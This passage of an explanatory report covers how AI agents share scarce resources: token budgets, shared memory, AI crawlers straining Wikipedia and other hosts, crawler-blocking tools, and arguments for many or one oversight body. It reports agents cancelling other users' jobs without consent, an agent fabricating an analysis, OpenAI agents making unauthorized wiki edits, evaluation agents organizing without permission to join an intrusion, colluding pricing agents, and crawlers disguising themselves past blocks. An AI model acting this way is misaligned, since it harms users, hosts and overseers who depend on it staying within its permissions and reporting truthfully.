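One remedy is a program that sits between the agents and the service they use. It limits how many requests run at once, halves that limit after an error and raises it slowly when replies come quickly. Each agent has a token budget, with a warning at 85%. At 100%, the program saves the agent's work and stops it. In tests with ten or more agents, 72–100% of them failed without the program and 0–18% with it. Retrying failed requests after a growing, partly random wait helped most, and limiting simultaneous requests was not enough. The tests used a simulated service and simulated agents that gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, which makes any retry look very effective.

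*ToolSched* (2026), which studies agents that share one computer, points out that an agent in its own isolated environment normally doesn't know that others exist. When a command fails because the machine is overloaded, the agent may retry repeatedly without waiting, adding to the load. Wi-Fi devices avoid this by waiting longer after each collision.

The eleven agents all worked for the same people, so they had no conflict of interest to resolve. No published experiment seems to have put agents with different principals on real, scarce computing capacity and compared ways of governing it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closest, but it uses a constructed environment. Between 4 and 16 researchers each give an agent a list of jobs to run overnight on a shared token budget that is too small for all the jobs. Each agent knows only how important its own user's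 jobs are. The score is the value of the completed work as a share of the highest value possible.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Talking helped, as it did in Ostrom's laboratory, but it worked far less well than a single coordinator. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Low scores in the larger teams were associated with inactivity, late starts and, above all, tokens used on jobs that never finished. Greed, which leads Hardin's herders to use too much grass, doesn't seem to be the main reason here, since many agents did nothing while others used the budget badly.

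The environment also let any agent cancel another's job. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without the users' consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, presumably because someone was setting priorities. Under the IAD framework, the team had no position rule making anyone responsible for the budget and no choice rule protecting a user's jobs.

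Adding a leader with no jobs of its own, a position rule, improved the Claude teams' scores at every size. This worked even when the leader could only advise. Teams whose leader was told to rank jobs by value outscored the single coordinator in groups of 4 and 8, but not in the largest groups. In a related test, four agents had to get software fixes through one or two testing machines before a deadline. Opus 5 teams got 81% of the possible value on their own and about 97% once they knew the release manager's order of priority, with or without a leader. The researchers supplied that order, so the result doesn't show whether four users with competing deadlines could agree on one.

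Abdullah X's *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) tests how a rule's wording affects requests. Four agents each ask once for part of 100 units of simulated compute. If they ask for more than 100 in total, each gets a share in proportion to its request, which encourages exaggeration. When all four need 40 units and ask for 40, each gets 25, but an agent that asks for 80 gets the full 40 it needs and leaves the others with 20 each. The equal "ration" used by Pitt and colleagues removes this incentive.

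Abdullah X capped requests at 30 and told only some agents the number. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximize everyone's welfare, 16 of 256 asked for exactly 30 when they could see the cap, compared with 2 of 256 when they could not. Adding a sentence that told them to request only what they needed reduced this to zero. Publishing a quota can therefore raise demand slightly.

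GPT-4.1 Mini agents divided the compute almost perfectly when each looked after its own principal (a score of 0.997 out of 1), but less well when each tried to maximize total welfare (0.825). Some agents asked for enough to cover everyone's needs, and when several did so, they crowded one another out. Under the welfare instruction, a congestion price raised the score to 0.968 and a hidden cap raised it to 0.958. Abdullah X found these differences after the main analysis and treats them as a hypothesis.

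### Thousands of self-run game servers

The largest body of evidence on rules for scarce computing concerns people. Players of the game Minecraft can host shared worlds on their own servers. Each player needs about a gigabyte of memory plus bandwidth, so even two can strain a basic machine. The owner pays for the server and by default makes all the rules. Owners set these rules by installing small programs called plugins, which can ban players, record who did what or limit the size of the world to save storage.

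In *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, Frey and Sumner (2018) contacted 370,000 servers several times a day for two years. They kept the 5,216 servers that had lasted at least a month and had reported their rules. They measured a server's success by the number of players who returned every week for a month. Only 35% of owners attracted any regular player besides themselves, and the median server lasted eight weeks.

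Servers meant for more players had more rules. Rules that protected memory, processing power and bandwidth were associated with success on larger servers, but not on small ones. This fits the queue, in which overuse does more damage as the number of independent users grows. Larger servers also gave their administrators more power, but rules that did this had no significant link to success, so the statistics don't support Frey and Sumner's inference that players benefit from a strong administrator.

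The results are correlations. Frey and Sumner argue that a server can't keep many regulars without first solving its resource problems, but they accept that a community may instead adopt rules because it has grown. Players could also easily move to another server and keep their identities and friends, which limits an owner's power over them. A researcher whose agent depends on the laboratory's only budget has no such option.

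### Shared memory and the errors in it

Many agents now save notes that later runs and other agents load. Reading a note doesn't use it up, and an operator can easily control who reads it, so a shared memory is closer to a club good than to a fishery. Its main problem is pollution, because a false entry misleads every agent that loads it but doesn't harm its author. If 1% of entries are false and an agent loads 50 entries, it has about a 40% chance of reading at least one false one.

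Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compare four ways of deciding what becomes shared memory:

| What decides | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so every note stays | Saving effort | Plausible errors persist |
| Software applying principles that people wrote | Large volumes | Gaps in the principles |
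| Automatic tests | Anything measurable | Notes that pass the test but don't help |
| A person or committee | Judgement and honesty | Delay and the approver's own bias |

Only lessons that all agents will rely on would need full review. Each agent's private notes, old records and the state of current tasks need lighter checks. Keeping some notes private also helps a reviewer agent stay different from the agent it reviews. When an approved entry proves wrong, a new version replaces it and the old one stays on record, with its author, evidence and approver.

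The evidence comes from one running system, with no comparison group. Before the system had any review, three false entries stayed in a memory file until an audit found them. Nobody knows how many entries were accurate, so the error rate can't be calculated. After review began, an agent made up an analysis of a source it hadn't read. The operator recorded the failure and approved a new rule that agents should decline to answer in such cases.

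Cuadros and colleagues match their design to Ostrom's principles. The design has boundaries between private and shared notes, monitoring through the record of who wrote what, and a human who settles conflicts. They also list graduated requirements for approval, but these differ from graduated sanctions, since an agent that submits false notes faces no penalty. Collective choice is missing too, because the operator approved all eight principles in the system. One approver may be enough for a memory with a dozen recorded events. If 100 agents each proposed ten notes a day and each note took two minutes to check, checking them would take about 33 hours a day.

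Shared notes can replace some messages between agents. In another test by Paliskara and colleagues, patients' agents competed for appointments at a full clinic that kept shared notes. For four of the five models, agents that couldn't message one another did at least as well as those that could. But having the facts did not guarantee good decisions. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team failed to book that patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases.

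### "Artificial commons"

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* is a position paper from a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues. They argue that the tools, finite resources, room for action and decision authority that agents share "form artificial commons", in which the familiar failures can return, among them free-riding, overuse and punishment that sets off more punishment. Their poster gives open-source code, public databases and compute as examples. Ostrom's two properties give a different answer for each:

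| Shared thing | Costly to keep users out? | Does use leave less for others? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, one key per customer | No | Yes | Private |
| Compute, free accounts for all | Yes | Yes | Common pool |
| A team's token budget | Not outsiders, but members can all draw on it | Yes | Common pool within the team |
| Open-source code | Yes | No | Public |
| The time of the people who maintain that code | Yes, if anyone may submit changes | Yes | Common pool |
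| Shared memory | No | No, though errors spoil it | Club |

Decision authority fits none of these kinds well. Agents don't use up a right to decide by exercising it, and a group that lacks that right needs a position rule. The label is therefore accurate for shared budgets and open free tiers but misleading for much of the rest. A limit on use protects a token budget, but a shared memory needs checks on what agents add, and open-source code needs contributors.

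The paper's broader claim, that researchers should test agents together with their institutions because well-behaved agents can still produce bad results as a group, is better supported. The welfare-minded agents that crowded one another out are a small example. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues focus on sanctions but insist that agent societies don't simply need more punishment. The results from teams on a shared token budget support that caution, since a fine for overuse would have done nothing about the agents that never started.

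## The open web under load from AI crawlers and agents

A laboratory can keep strangers away from its token budget, but the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, wants strangers to read its pages and download its data for free. Shutting people out would take technical work and defeat the charity's purpose, so its servers are a common-pool resource, like the public data server limited to 100 requests an hour. The servers of many software projects, forums and archives are too. AI companies send these sites crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages in bulk, and increasingly also agents that open pages for a particular person.

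Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom extended the study of commons to knowledge in a 2003 article and in a book they edited, *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007). They distinguished ideas, the artifacts that express them (an article, a photograph) and the facilities that store the artifacts (a library, a server). Reading an article doesn't use up its ideas, but it uses a little of the server's capacity. The open web can therefore fail in two ways. Crawlers can overload the servers, which is a problem of appropriation, or people can stop writing, which is a problem of provision. People could stop writing even if the servers had capacity to spare, for example if readers got their answers from a chatbot and never visited the site whose volunteers wrote them.

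### What crawlers cost a host

A crawler usually costs a host more than human readers who open the same number of pages. According to Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*, Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers and serves the rest from a core data centre, which is more expensive. Suppose 1,000 readers near one data centre each open one of the same 20 articles. The core sends each article once, and the nearby copies serve the remaining requests. A crawler that reads 1,000 different obscure pages sends the core 1,000 requests, 50 times as many.

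In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic, nearly double their share of page views, according to IBM's *Can humans and bots share the Internet?*. By March 2026 the Foundation was blocking or slowing about 25% of all automated requests, up to billions a day, because the crawlers broke its policies. Its *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) describes crawlers that imitate ordinary browsers and send requests through residential proxy networks, whose operators sell access to people's home and phone connections. One network can include hundreds of millions of addresses, so blocking them one at a time achieves little.

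It is also hard to tell who is sending the traffic. A Wikimedia engineer quoted in The Signpost (2025) found that most traffic labelled as coming from OpenAI's or Anthropic's bots came from other senders using their names. In October 2026, after its own investigation, the Wikimedia Foundation attributed some activity to OpenAI's agents. They had made millions of requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, a public database tool, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the agents also edited wikis, mostly in test areas, without the approval that Wikipedia requires of bots. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyze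 the activity.

Smaller hosts are less able to absorb crawler traffic. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, reported in 2024 that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in one month and cost it more than $5,000. In 2025 a system administrator at GNOME, a free desktop for Linux, put a test that browsers pass automatically in front of the project's code server. Only 3% of the 81,000 requests received in about two and a half hours passed. Some of the failed requests may have come from people with unusual browsers, but hardly all of them.

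### What the host gets back

Website owners tolerated search engines' crawlers because search results sent them readers. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, tracks this exchange with a ratio. Its *The crawl-to-click gap* defines the ratio as the number of pages a company's bots crawl for each page that a user clicks back to. The monthly values below come from *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), for which the marketing firm SEOmator compiled Cloudflare's data.

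| Company | January 2026 | May | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 12,873 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 1,065 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 138 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Mistral | 22 | 50 | 29,943 | no visits counted |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The gap between Google and the AI companies is real, but the exact numbers are uncertain. TechnologyChecker (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data, gives ratios of 11,122 for Anthropic and 857 for OpenAI in May. OpenAI's rise in October is mostly a measurement error, because Cloudflare counts a visit only if the browser reports which site it came from, and links from ChatGPT largely stopped passing that on. Visits from ChatGPT to SEOmator's website rose by 48% that month. Google's low ratio includes ordinary search, so it does not show how many readers Google's AI answers send to other sites.

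The ratio also doesn't measure load. A company that halves both its crawling and its referrals keeps the same ratio but puts half the load on the host. Across Cloudflare's network in October, AI bots made 6.3% of requests and mixed-purpose crawlers such as Googlebot another 4.0%, compared with 35.0% for people and 54.6% for other bots. Cloudflare's chief executive said in June that bots had overtaken people online, but on these figures most bot requests were unrelated to AI. These are averages, and a site with many old pages of text attracts far more crawling than a restaurant's home page.

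### Whether contributors leave

Wikipedia needs visitors because some of them become editors or donors. The Wikimedia Foundation's *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026), an Arabic post whose title means "New trends in the use of Wikipedia", reports an estimated fall of about 8% in human page views compared with the same months of 2024. The Foundation first had to correct its counts because many apparent readers in May and June 2025, mostly from Brazil, were bots built to evade detection. It believes AI answers and social media explain the fall, but a comparison of two years can't confirm this because much else changed between them.

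The evidence on clicks has similar limits. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study that recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. Users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits where an AI summary appeared and in 15% of visits without one. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and questions that trigger a summary may be easier to answer without a click. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) cites a University of Washington paper that estimates Google's summaries reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure of referrals.

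The strongest causal evidence on contribution comes from question-and-answer sites. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to the other sites. Post quality, measured by users' votes, did not change significantly, and experts cut back about as much as beginners, so the decline was not limited to repetitive questions. The estimate is causal if activity on the sites would have followed parallel trends without ChatGPT, which nobody can check directly.

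Other communities held up better. Gordon Burtch and colleagues (2024) also found a decline at Stack Overflow but none in Reddit's programming communities, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers. Neal Reeves and colleagues (2024) compared twelve language editions of Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT's release and found no drop in views, visitors, edits or editors, although views grew less where ChatGPT was available. Their data end too early to cover AI summaries in search results.

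None of this shows that crawling itself drives contributors away. People asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow because ChatGPT could answer them, and blocking crawlers today would not remove what existing models have already learned. If one Wikipedia visitor in 10,000 became an editor, losing 8 million visits would mean 800 fewer new editors, but the readers who leave first are probably those who wanted one quick fact and were unlikely to edit.

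### The file that asks crawlers to stay away

Since 1994 websites have stated their wishes in a text file called robots.txt. Two lines are enough to ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away from an entire site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Robots.txt cannot block crawlers, and *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes the protocol as dependent on good faith and voluntary compliance. Search engines followed it because they wanted sites to keep admitting them. Training crawlers have less need for continued access, since one copy of a page may be enough. The same paper cites a study that found the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, obeyed robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites another that found moderate compliance, with some violations due to bots using false names.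 In December 2025, a federal judge in New York held in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt does not amount to breaking through a technical barrier. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

Restrictions on crawling spread quickly after AI companies began to name their crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues tracked the robots.txt files and terms of service of sites in three large training datasets. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in those datasets that was restricted for AI crawlers rose from almost zero to more than 5%. For the most actively maintained sites, it rose to more than a quarter. Sites that supply a lot of text restrict access far more often than ordinary sites.

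Many of these files don't reflect a decision by the site's owner. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. A default set by a hosting or e-commerce platform accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Where a platform opts its customers out automatically, 60–95% of its sites carry the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where owners have to switch it on.

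A platform's default settings can have legal effects in the European Union. A 2019 directive allows text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use by machine-readable means, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such a reservation. Depending on the platform's default, a site owner may have reserved her rights without knowing it or may have failed to reserve them.

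### Signatures, prices and puzzles

The other remedies make preferences more precise, identify the crawler or make crawling cost something. Their status in late 2026 varies a good deal:

| Measure | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI preferences at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | A common vocabulary for allowing some uses and refusing others | Missed its first deadline, August 2025, and is not among the signals Lawenda lists |
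| Web Bot Auth | A signature on each request | On 0.1% of 114,605 leading domains, according to SEOmator |
| Really Simple Licensing | Licence terms and prices that crawlers can read | Version 1.0 came out in December 2025 |
| Paid crawling at Cloudflare | A charge for access | Became Pay Per Use in July 2026, with its first partners |
| Proof of work | A small computation before a page loads | In use on many open-source sites, though some crawlers pass |

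The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, started its group on AI preferences in 2025, and negotiations continue. One difficulty is that "search" and "training" overlap when a search engine answers questions with a language model. Meanwhile, Cloudflare introduced its own format, a line in robots.txt such as "Content-Signal: ai-train=no", which accounted for 81% of the Czech opt-outs in Lawenda's study.

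With Web Bot Auth, a crawler's operator publishes one key and signs every request with a matching secret key. The host checks the signature against the published key, and an impostor who copies the crawler's name can't produce a valid one. This would have saved Wikimedia much of the work of identifying who was sending its requests. However, a signature proves only who sent a request, and an operator that wants to hide can leave its requests unsigned.

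Really Simple Licensing lets a site attach terms to its robots.txt file, such as free use with attribution or a fee per crawl. A group of publishers and web companies launched it in September 2025, when no large AI company had publicly agreed to honour it. Like robots.txt, the terms are a request that crawlers can ignore unless something else enforces them. Cloudflare can enforce a price because it stands between the crawler and the site. Its 2025 scheme, Pay Per Crawl, refused crawlers that had no paid arrangement, quoted them a price, and let them try again after agreeing to pay. *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* (Campbell, 2026) reports the scheme's change to Pay Per Use.

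Charging a crawler works only if the host can do without it. Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI, so a small site that blocks it may disappear from search results. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) sorts bots into search, agent and training categories. Since 15 September 2026, sites new to Cloudflare have blocked training and agent bots by default on pages that show ads. The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* (2026) notes that crawlers with several purposes fall under the strictest applicable rule, which puts pressure on Google to split its crawler.

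The best-known puzzle is Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in 2025 and which GNOME used in the test above. The visitor's browser must find a number that, when combined with a given text and scrambled by a standard function, produces a result starting with, for example, four zeros. Each character of the result has 16 possible values, so this takes 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average, perhaps half a second of work. The browser then gets a pass for several days. A crawler that throws away the pass and solves the puzzle for each of 10,000 pages needs about 83 minutes of computing, which costs very little. The puzzle mainly stops crawlers that don't run its script, and in August 2025 Codeberg, a non-profit code host, reported that AI crawlers could now solve it.

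### Hosts without a common council

Ostrom's first principle requires people to know who may use the resource, but most web hosts can't tell who is crawling their sites. Wikimedia lets anyone crawl slowly, and the more strongly a bot's operator identifies itself, the more requests the bot may send. This gives operators a reason to be honest about who they are, which a plain block does not.

Each host monitors crawlers on its own. In Ostrom's cases the monitors were often users who had an interest in catching cheats, but AI companies have little reason to report one another's crawlers, and a volunteer project may have nobody to read its logs. Cloudflare pools this work. Because it sees requests to millions of sites, it can recognize a crawler that would look harmless on any one of them. Ostrom's studies of police found a similar division of labour, with local patrols and shared crime laboratories.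 Cloudflare, however, is a private company that also sets the default rules for crawlers and runs the system that charges them for access.

Hosts usually sanction a crawler by blocking it. Across Cloudflare's network, the share of crawler requests that returned a 4xx error, the class that includes refusals and missing pages, rose from 33.1% in January to 38.9% in October. Slowing a crawler down, as Wikimedia does, is milder, and a host could lengthen the delay with each offence. But an operator can escape its record by changing its name and addresses, as a DAO member can by switching to a new wallet.

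Crawler operators and hosts also have no low-cost forum for settling disputes. When Wikimedia traced activity to OpenAI's agents, it published a blog post, and OpenAI answered through a spokesperson. The other option is a lawsuit. Anyone may take part in the IETF's work, but its groups decide only how a site can express a preference, which leaves open how many pages a crawler may take and who pays for an outage. Platforms make many of the rules through their defaults, and neither the volunteers who write the pages nor the readers have a vote on them. This is the largest gap between the open web and the commons that Ostrom studied.

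### Fair return or enclosure

The case for charging starts from the Foundation's remark that "our content is free, our infrastructure is not". Since 2021 the Foundation has sold large companies a faster service, Wikimedia Enterprise, with guaranteed availability and conveniently formatted data. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) presents the service as a response to the load from bots. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have signed deals. OpenAI isn't a partner, according to Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*. Ordinary readers still pay nothing, and charging the heaviest users fits Ostrom's second principle, under which those who take more contribute more.

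*Mining the commons* accepts that these deals may only recover costs but calls them "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the fencing off of shared land for private gain. Hess and Ostrom had already listed enclosure among the typical threats to knowledge commons, alongside pollution and a failure to sustain the resource. Molly White, who writes the newsletter *Citation Needed*, argues that it shouldn't matter whether a child learns compound interest from Wikipedia or from a chatbot that learned it there. In her view, open projects should oppose only the uses that threaten open access itself, even if they dislike others.

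The two sides disagree less than they seem to if fees pay for the servers rather than the text. A company that pays Wikimedia for fast delivery gains no exclusive right to the articles, and anyone else can still copy them more slowly. A licence that charges for the text itself, however, shrinks the commons and favours companies that can afford it. This distinction also suggests that hosts should publish free bulk copies for those who can't pay, as Wikimedia does.

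Blocks are harder to defend because they affect people who caused none of the load. In August 2025 Reddit began to limit what the Internet Archive could save of its pages, saying that AI companies were taking Reddit's posts from the archive. Website lists derived from Common Crawl miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs because sites that block its crawler never enter the lists, so researchers who rely on them would underestimate how many sites object. Blocks also lower the quality of the data available to crawlers. Lawenda cites a comparison in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. Puzzles such as Anubis lock out readers whose browsers don't run scripts.

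In July 2026, Tarkowski and Valdelli, of the think tank Open Future and Wikimedia's Swiss association, proposed that the Wikimedia movement join with public AI developers to build and govern the interfaces through which people reach its knowledge. Unlike a fee or a block, this would address the supply of contributors, but it would need more money and partners than most volunteer projects have.

### When the visitor is a program

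All these rules assume that a host can tell visitors from crawlers, but an agent that compares hotel prices for one person is partly a visitor and partly a crawler. Cloudflare found that crawling triggered by users' requests grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, though from a low base. In October 2026 it made up 3.9% of AI bots' traffic. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* points out that a site cannot ask agents to stay away and can only block them.

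Many sites already refuse agents that announce themselves. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, visited 555 merchant sites with two programs that identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%), and the share was 43% among the 35 travel sites. An agent inside a person's own browser sends the same identification as the browser and looks like an ordinary customer to the host, so blocking only declared agents gives an advantage to undeclared ones.

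Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerned this kind of agent. Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet disguised its requests as normal browsing and continued after several demands to stop. In March 2026 a federal judge granted a temporary ban, which never took effect because Perplexity appealed. The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), the court reasoned that the federal computer-hacking law concerns access by a person, that the agent is "a tool, not a person", and that the user was the one who accessed Amazon. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* calls it the first such ruling by a federal appeals court. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon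 Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place in September.

The ruling doesn't create a general right to send agents to any site. The judges relied partly on the fact that Comet's requests ran through the user's own device, so a court might treat an agent that logs in from its developer's servers differently. The case continues in the lower court, where Amazon can still argue that Perplexity broke its terms of service or committed another civil wrong. Reddit sued Anthropic for breach of contract in June 2025 over the scraping of its users' posts. The better-known copyright suits, such as the New York Times's against OpenAI, concern what developers may do with text once they have it. They will affect how much developers pay publishers, but they don't limit the load on servers.

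An agent may also open 50 pages where its user would have opened five, and it ignores the ads that pay for them. An online shop can handle the load by giving each customer's account the same hourly page limit, whether the customer or an agent is using it. Wikipedia's readers don't log in, and the Wikimedia Foundation doesn't want to track them, so it can't set a limit per person without reducing their privacy.

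## Layered authority over agents and the case for central safety control

A website operator can block an agent that misbehaves, but the agent can carry on at the next site. Those who run a lake, a radio band or a DAO have the same limit, because they can protect only their own resource. Agents from many companies now move between resources, so somebody has to decide who may stop an agent everywhere. Polycentric governance would leave this to many bodies with their own rules, while the alternative is one authority with the power to halt any agent wherever it runs.

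### Rule by agents and rule by the people behind them

The number of centres is a separate question from who sits in them, and arguments about agents often mix the two:

| | One centre | Several centres |
|---|---|---|
| Agents decide | The king who could empty a $120 pool | The competing leaders whom members could leave, though leaving did little to restrain them |
| People and firms decide | A regulator that can halt any agent | The companies that manage access to the CBRS radio band |

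All of Ostrom's field evidence is about people, such as fishers and farmers, who bore the losses when a rule failed and whose neighbours could fine or shun them. Most of the experiments with language models test agents that decide for themselves. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable as an employer can with an apprentice. Well-run village forests therefore don't show that agents should govern themselves, and agents that empty a simulated lake don't show that their owners couldn't agree on a limit.

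Few writers want agents to have final authority. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, want people to define and record each agent's objectives and to lead the audits. Writers disagree more about whether the people in charge should form one authority or many (the bottom row of the table).

### The case for several centres

Ostrom held that bodies trying different rules in parallel will sooner find rules that fit. Harré (2025) applies this view to AI in *From Firms to Computation*, and adds that each additional body with a veto makes the whole system harder to capture.

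His example of missing local knowledge is a scheduling program at Amazon. It gave some workers shifts less than eight hours apart, which company policy allowed. The program did not account for how people got to work or who looked after their children. Workers had no say in its design and no quick way to dispute a schedule. Absences and safety incidents rose, workers protested, and the company eventually dropped the program. Almeida and colleagues propose small supervised trials to catch such problems early. They cite GovAI, a platform where Australian public servants develop and test their own uses of AI.

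Harré models experimentation as a population of organizations in which a set of rules spreads if it scores above average. The score is the performance the rules produce minus the cost of monitoring and enforcement. Suppose half the firms watch their agents closely, which yields 12 and costs 5, and the other half watch them lightly, which yields 10 and costs 1. Light monitoring scores 9 and close monitoring 7, so light monitoring spreads without any official having to work out in advance which is better.

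With several overseers, one can also stop a dangerous agent that another misses. If each of three bodies fails to stop a dangerous agent 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail only 0.1% of the time. But adding overseers also increases false alarms. If each wrongly halts a harmless agent 5% of the time, again independently, at least one of the three does so 14% of the time.

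A large working example is ICANN, which has coordinated the internet's domain names since 1998. Governments, companies, civil-society groups and engineers all take part in its decisions, and the community can remove board members. When the US government gave up its oversight role in 2016, the participants strengthened these checks and the system kept running. But Harré chose ICANN as an example of success, and ICANN manages domain names, which can't try to evade rules as AI agents might.

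### Törnberg's seven principles

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) adapts this tradition to populations of agents. It draws on Ostrom, on philosophers who study how groups come to know things, and on organizational research. Its running example is a scientific journal whose authors, reviewers and editors are all agents.

| Principle | Problem it addresses | In the journal |
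|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal provision of shared goods | Members benefit without contributing | Operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them to submit papers |
| Accountable and contestable authority | Those in charge become biased or captured | Editors keep their powers only if they do good work, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | One judgement distorts another | Whether a finding is sound is one decision, and how much attention it deserves is another |
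| Independent perspectives | Agents with a common model make the same mistakes | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and judge before seeing one another's reviews |
| Criticism and correction | Errors stay in the record | Replications and challenges earn rewards, and the record can change |
| Human direction, delegated autonomy | A capable group pursues the wrong goals | People set research goals, and agents choose the methods |
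| Learning and adaptation | Rules have unintended effects | Researchers compare groups under different rules and revise the rules |

The principle of independent perspectives has no counterpart in Ostrom's list, since the fishers she studied were not copies of one another. The principle of human direction draws on her distinction between constitutional and operational rules. Under it, people keep authority over purposes and acceptable risks, and agents make the daily decisions. But Törnberg doesn't specify whether one body or many should hold that human authority, so supporters of either arrangement could accept all seven principles.

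The principles are also untested. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that applies five of the principles, but he reports no results from it. He proposes an experiment that gives matched groups of agents the same models and tasks but different rules, and scores each group's achievements separately from whether it stays within its mandate. This could reveal conflicts between the principles. For example, openness makes agents easier to hold to account but may also help them coordinate without permission.

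### The case for one authority

The resource users Ostrom studied found good rules largely by trial and error, which works only if people survive the errors. When fishers ruin one bay, the next stays intact and their neighbours learn from the mistake. Suppose fifty bodies each oversee a fiftieth of all agents, and each has an independent 2% chance of a severe failure in any year. At least one then fails in 64% of years. If the damage stays local, an average of 2% of agents are affected each year, the same as under a single authority with a 2% chance of failing. If the damage spreads to everyone, all agents are affected in 64% of years, compared with 2% under the single authority.

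Competition between rules also goes wrong when a rule harms outsiders. In the monitoring example, suppose light monitoring causes 4 units of harm to people outside the firm. Its value to society is then 5, less than the 7 from close monitoring, but it still spreads because the firm's score doesn't include the harm.

Copying agents also makes local oversight harder, because copies can all make the same mistake at once. If a thousand agents each have an independent 1% chance of misreading an instruction, about ten will misread it, and local overseers can prepare for that. If the thousand are copies with the same weakness, there may be a 99% chance that none misreads it and a 1% chance that all do. Local experiments are also less informative with copies, since fifty local bodies whose agents run on one model may be repeating a single trial.

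Graduated sanctions also weaken when one owner can run many copies of an agent, each with its own record. In Harré's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player saves a year in prison by betraying its partner, but every betrayal already on its record adds a penalty. If that penalty is 0.4 years, a player that thinks only of the current round gains from its first three betrayals and loses from the fourth. A thousand copies with separate records can therefore betray 3,000 times before the penalties deter them all. If they share one record under their owner's name, the penalties deter them all after three betrayals. This matters in practice because security researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people.

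Agents may also act together against the rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) lists collusion as one of three ways groups of agents fail, alongside miscoordination and conflict. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately in an OpenAI evaluation organized themselves without permission, and hundreds joined an unauthorized intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Local overseers may not want to stop collusion in a market. Reid and colleagues describe sellers whose pricing agents all learn, without exchanging messages, that undercutting is unprofitable. The sellers earn more and their customers pay more, so the sellers are best placed to notice the collusion but have the least reason to report it.

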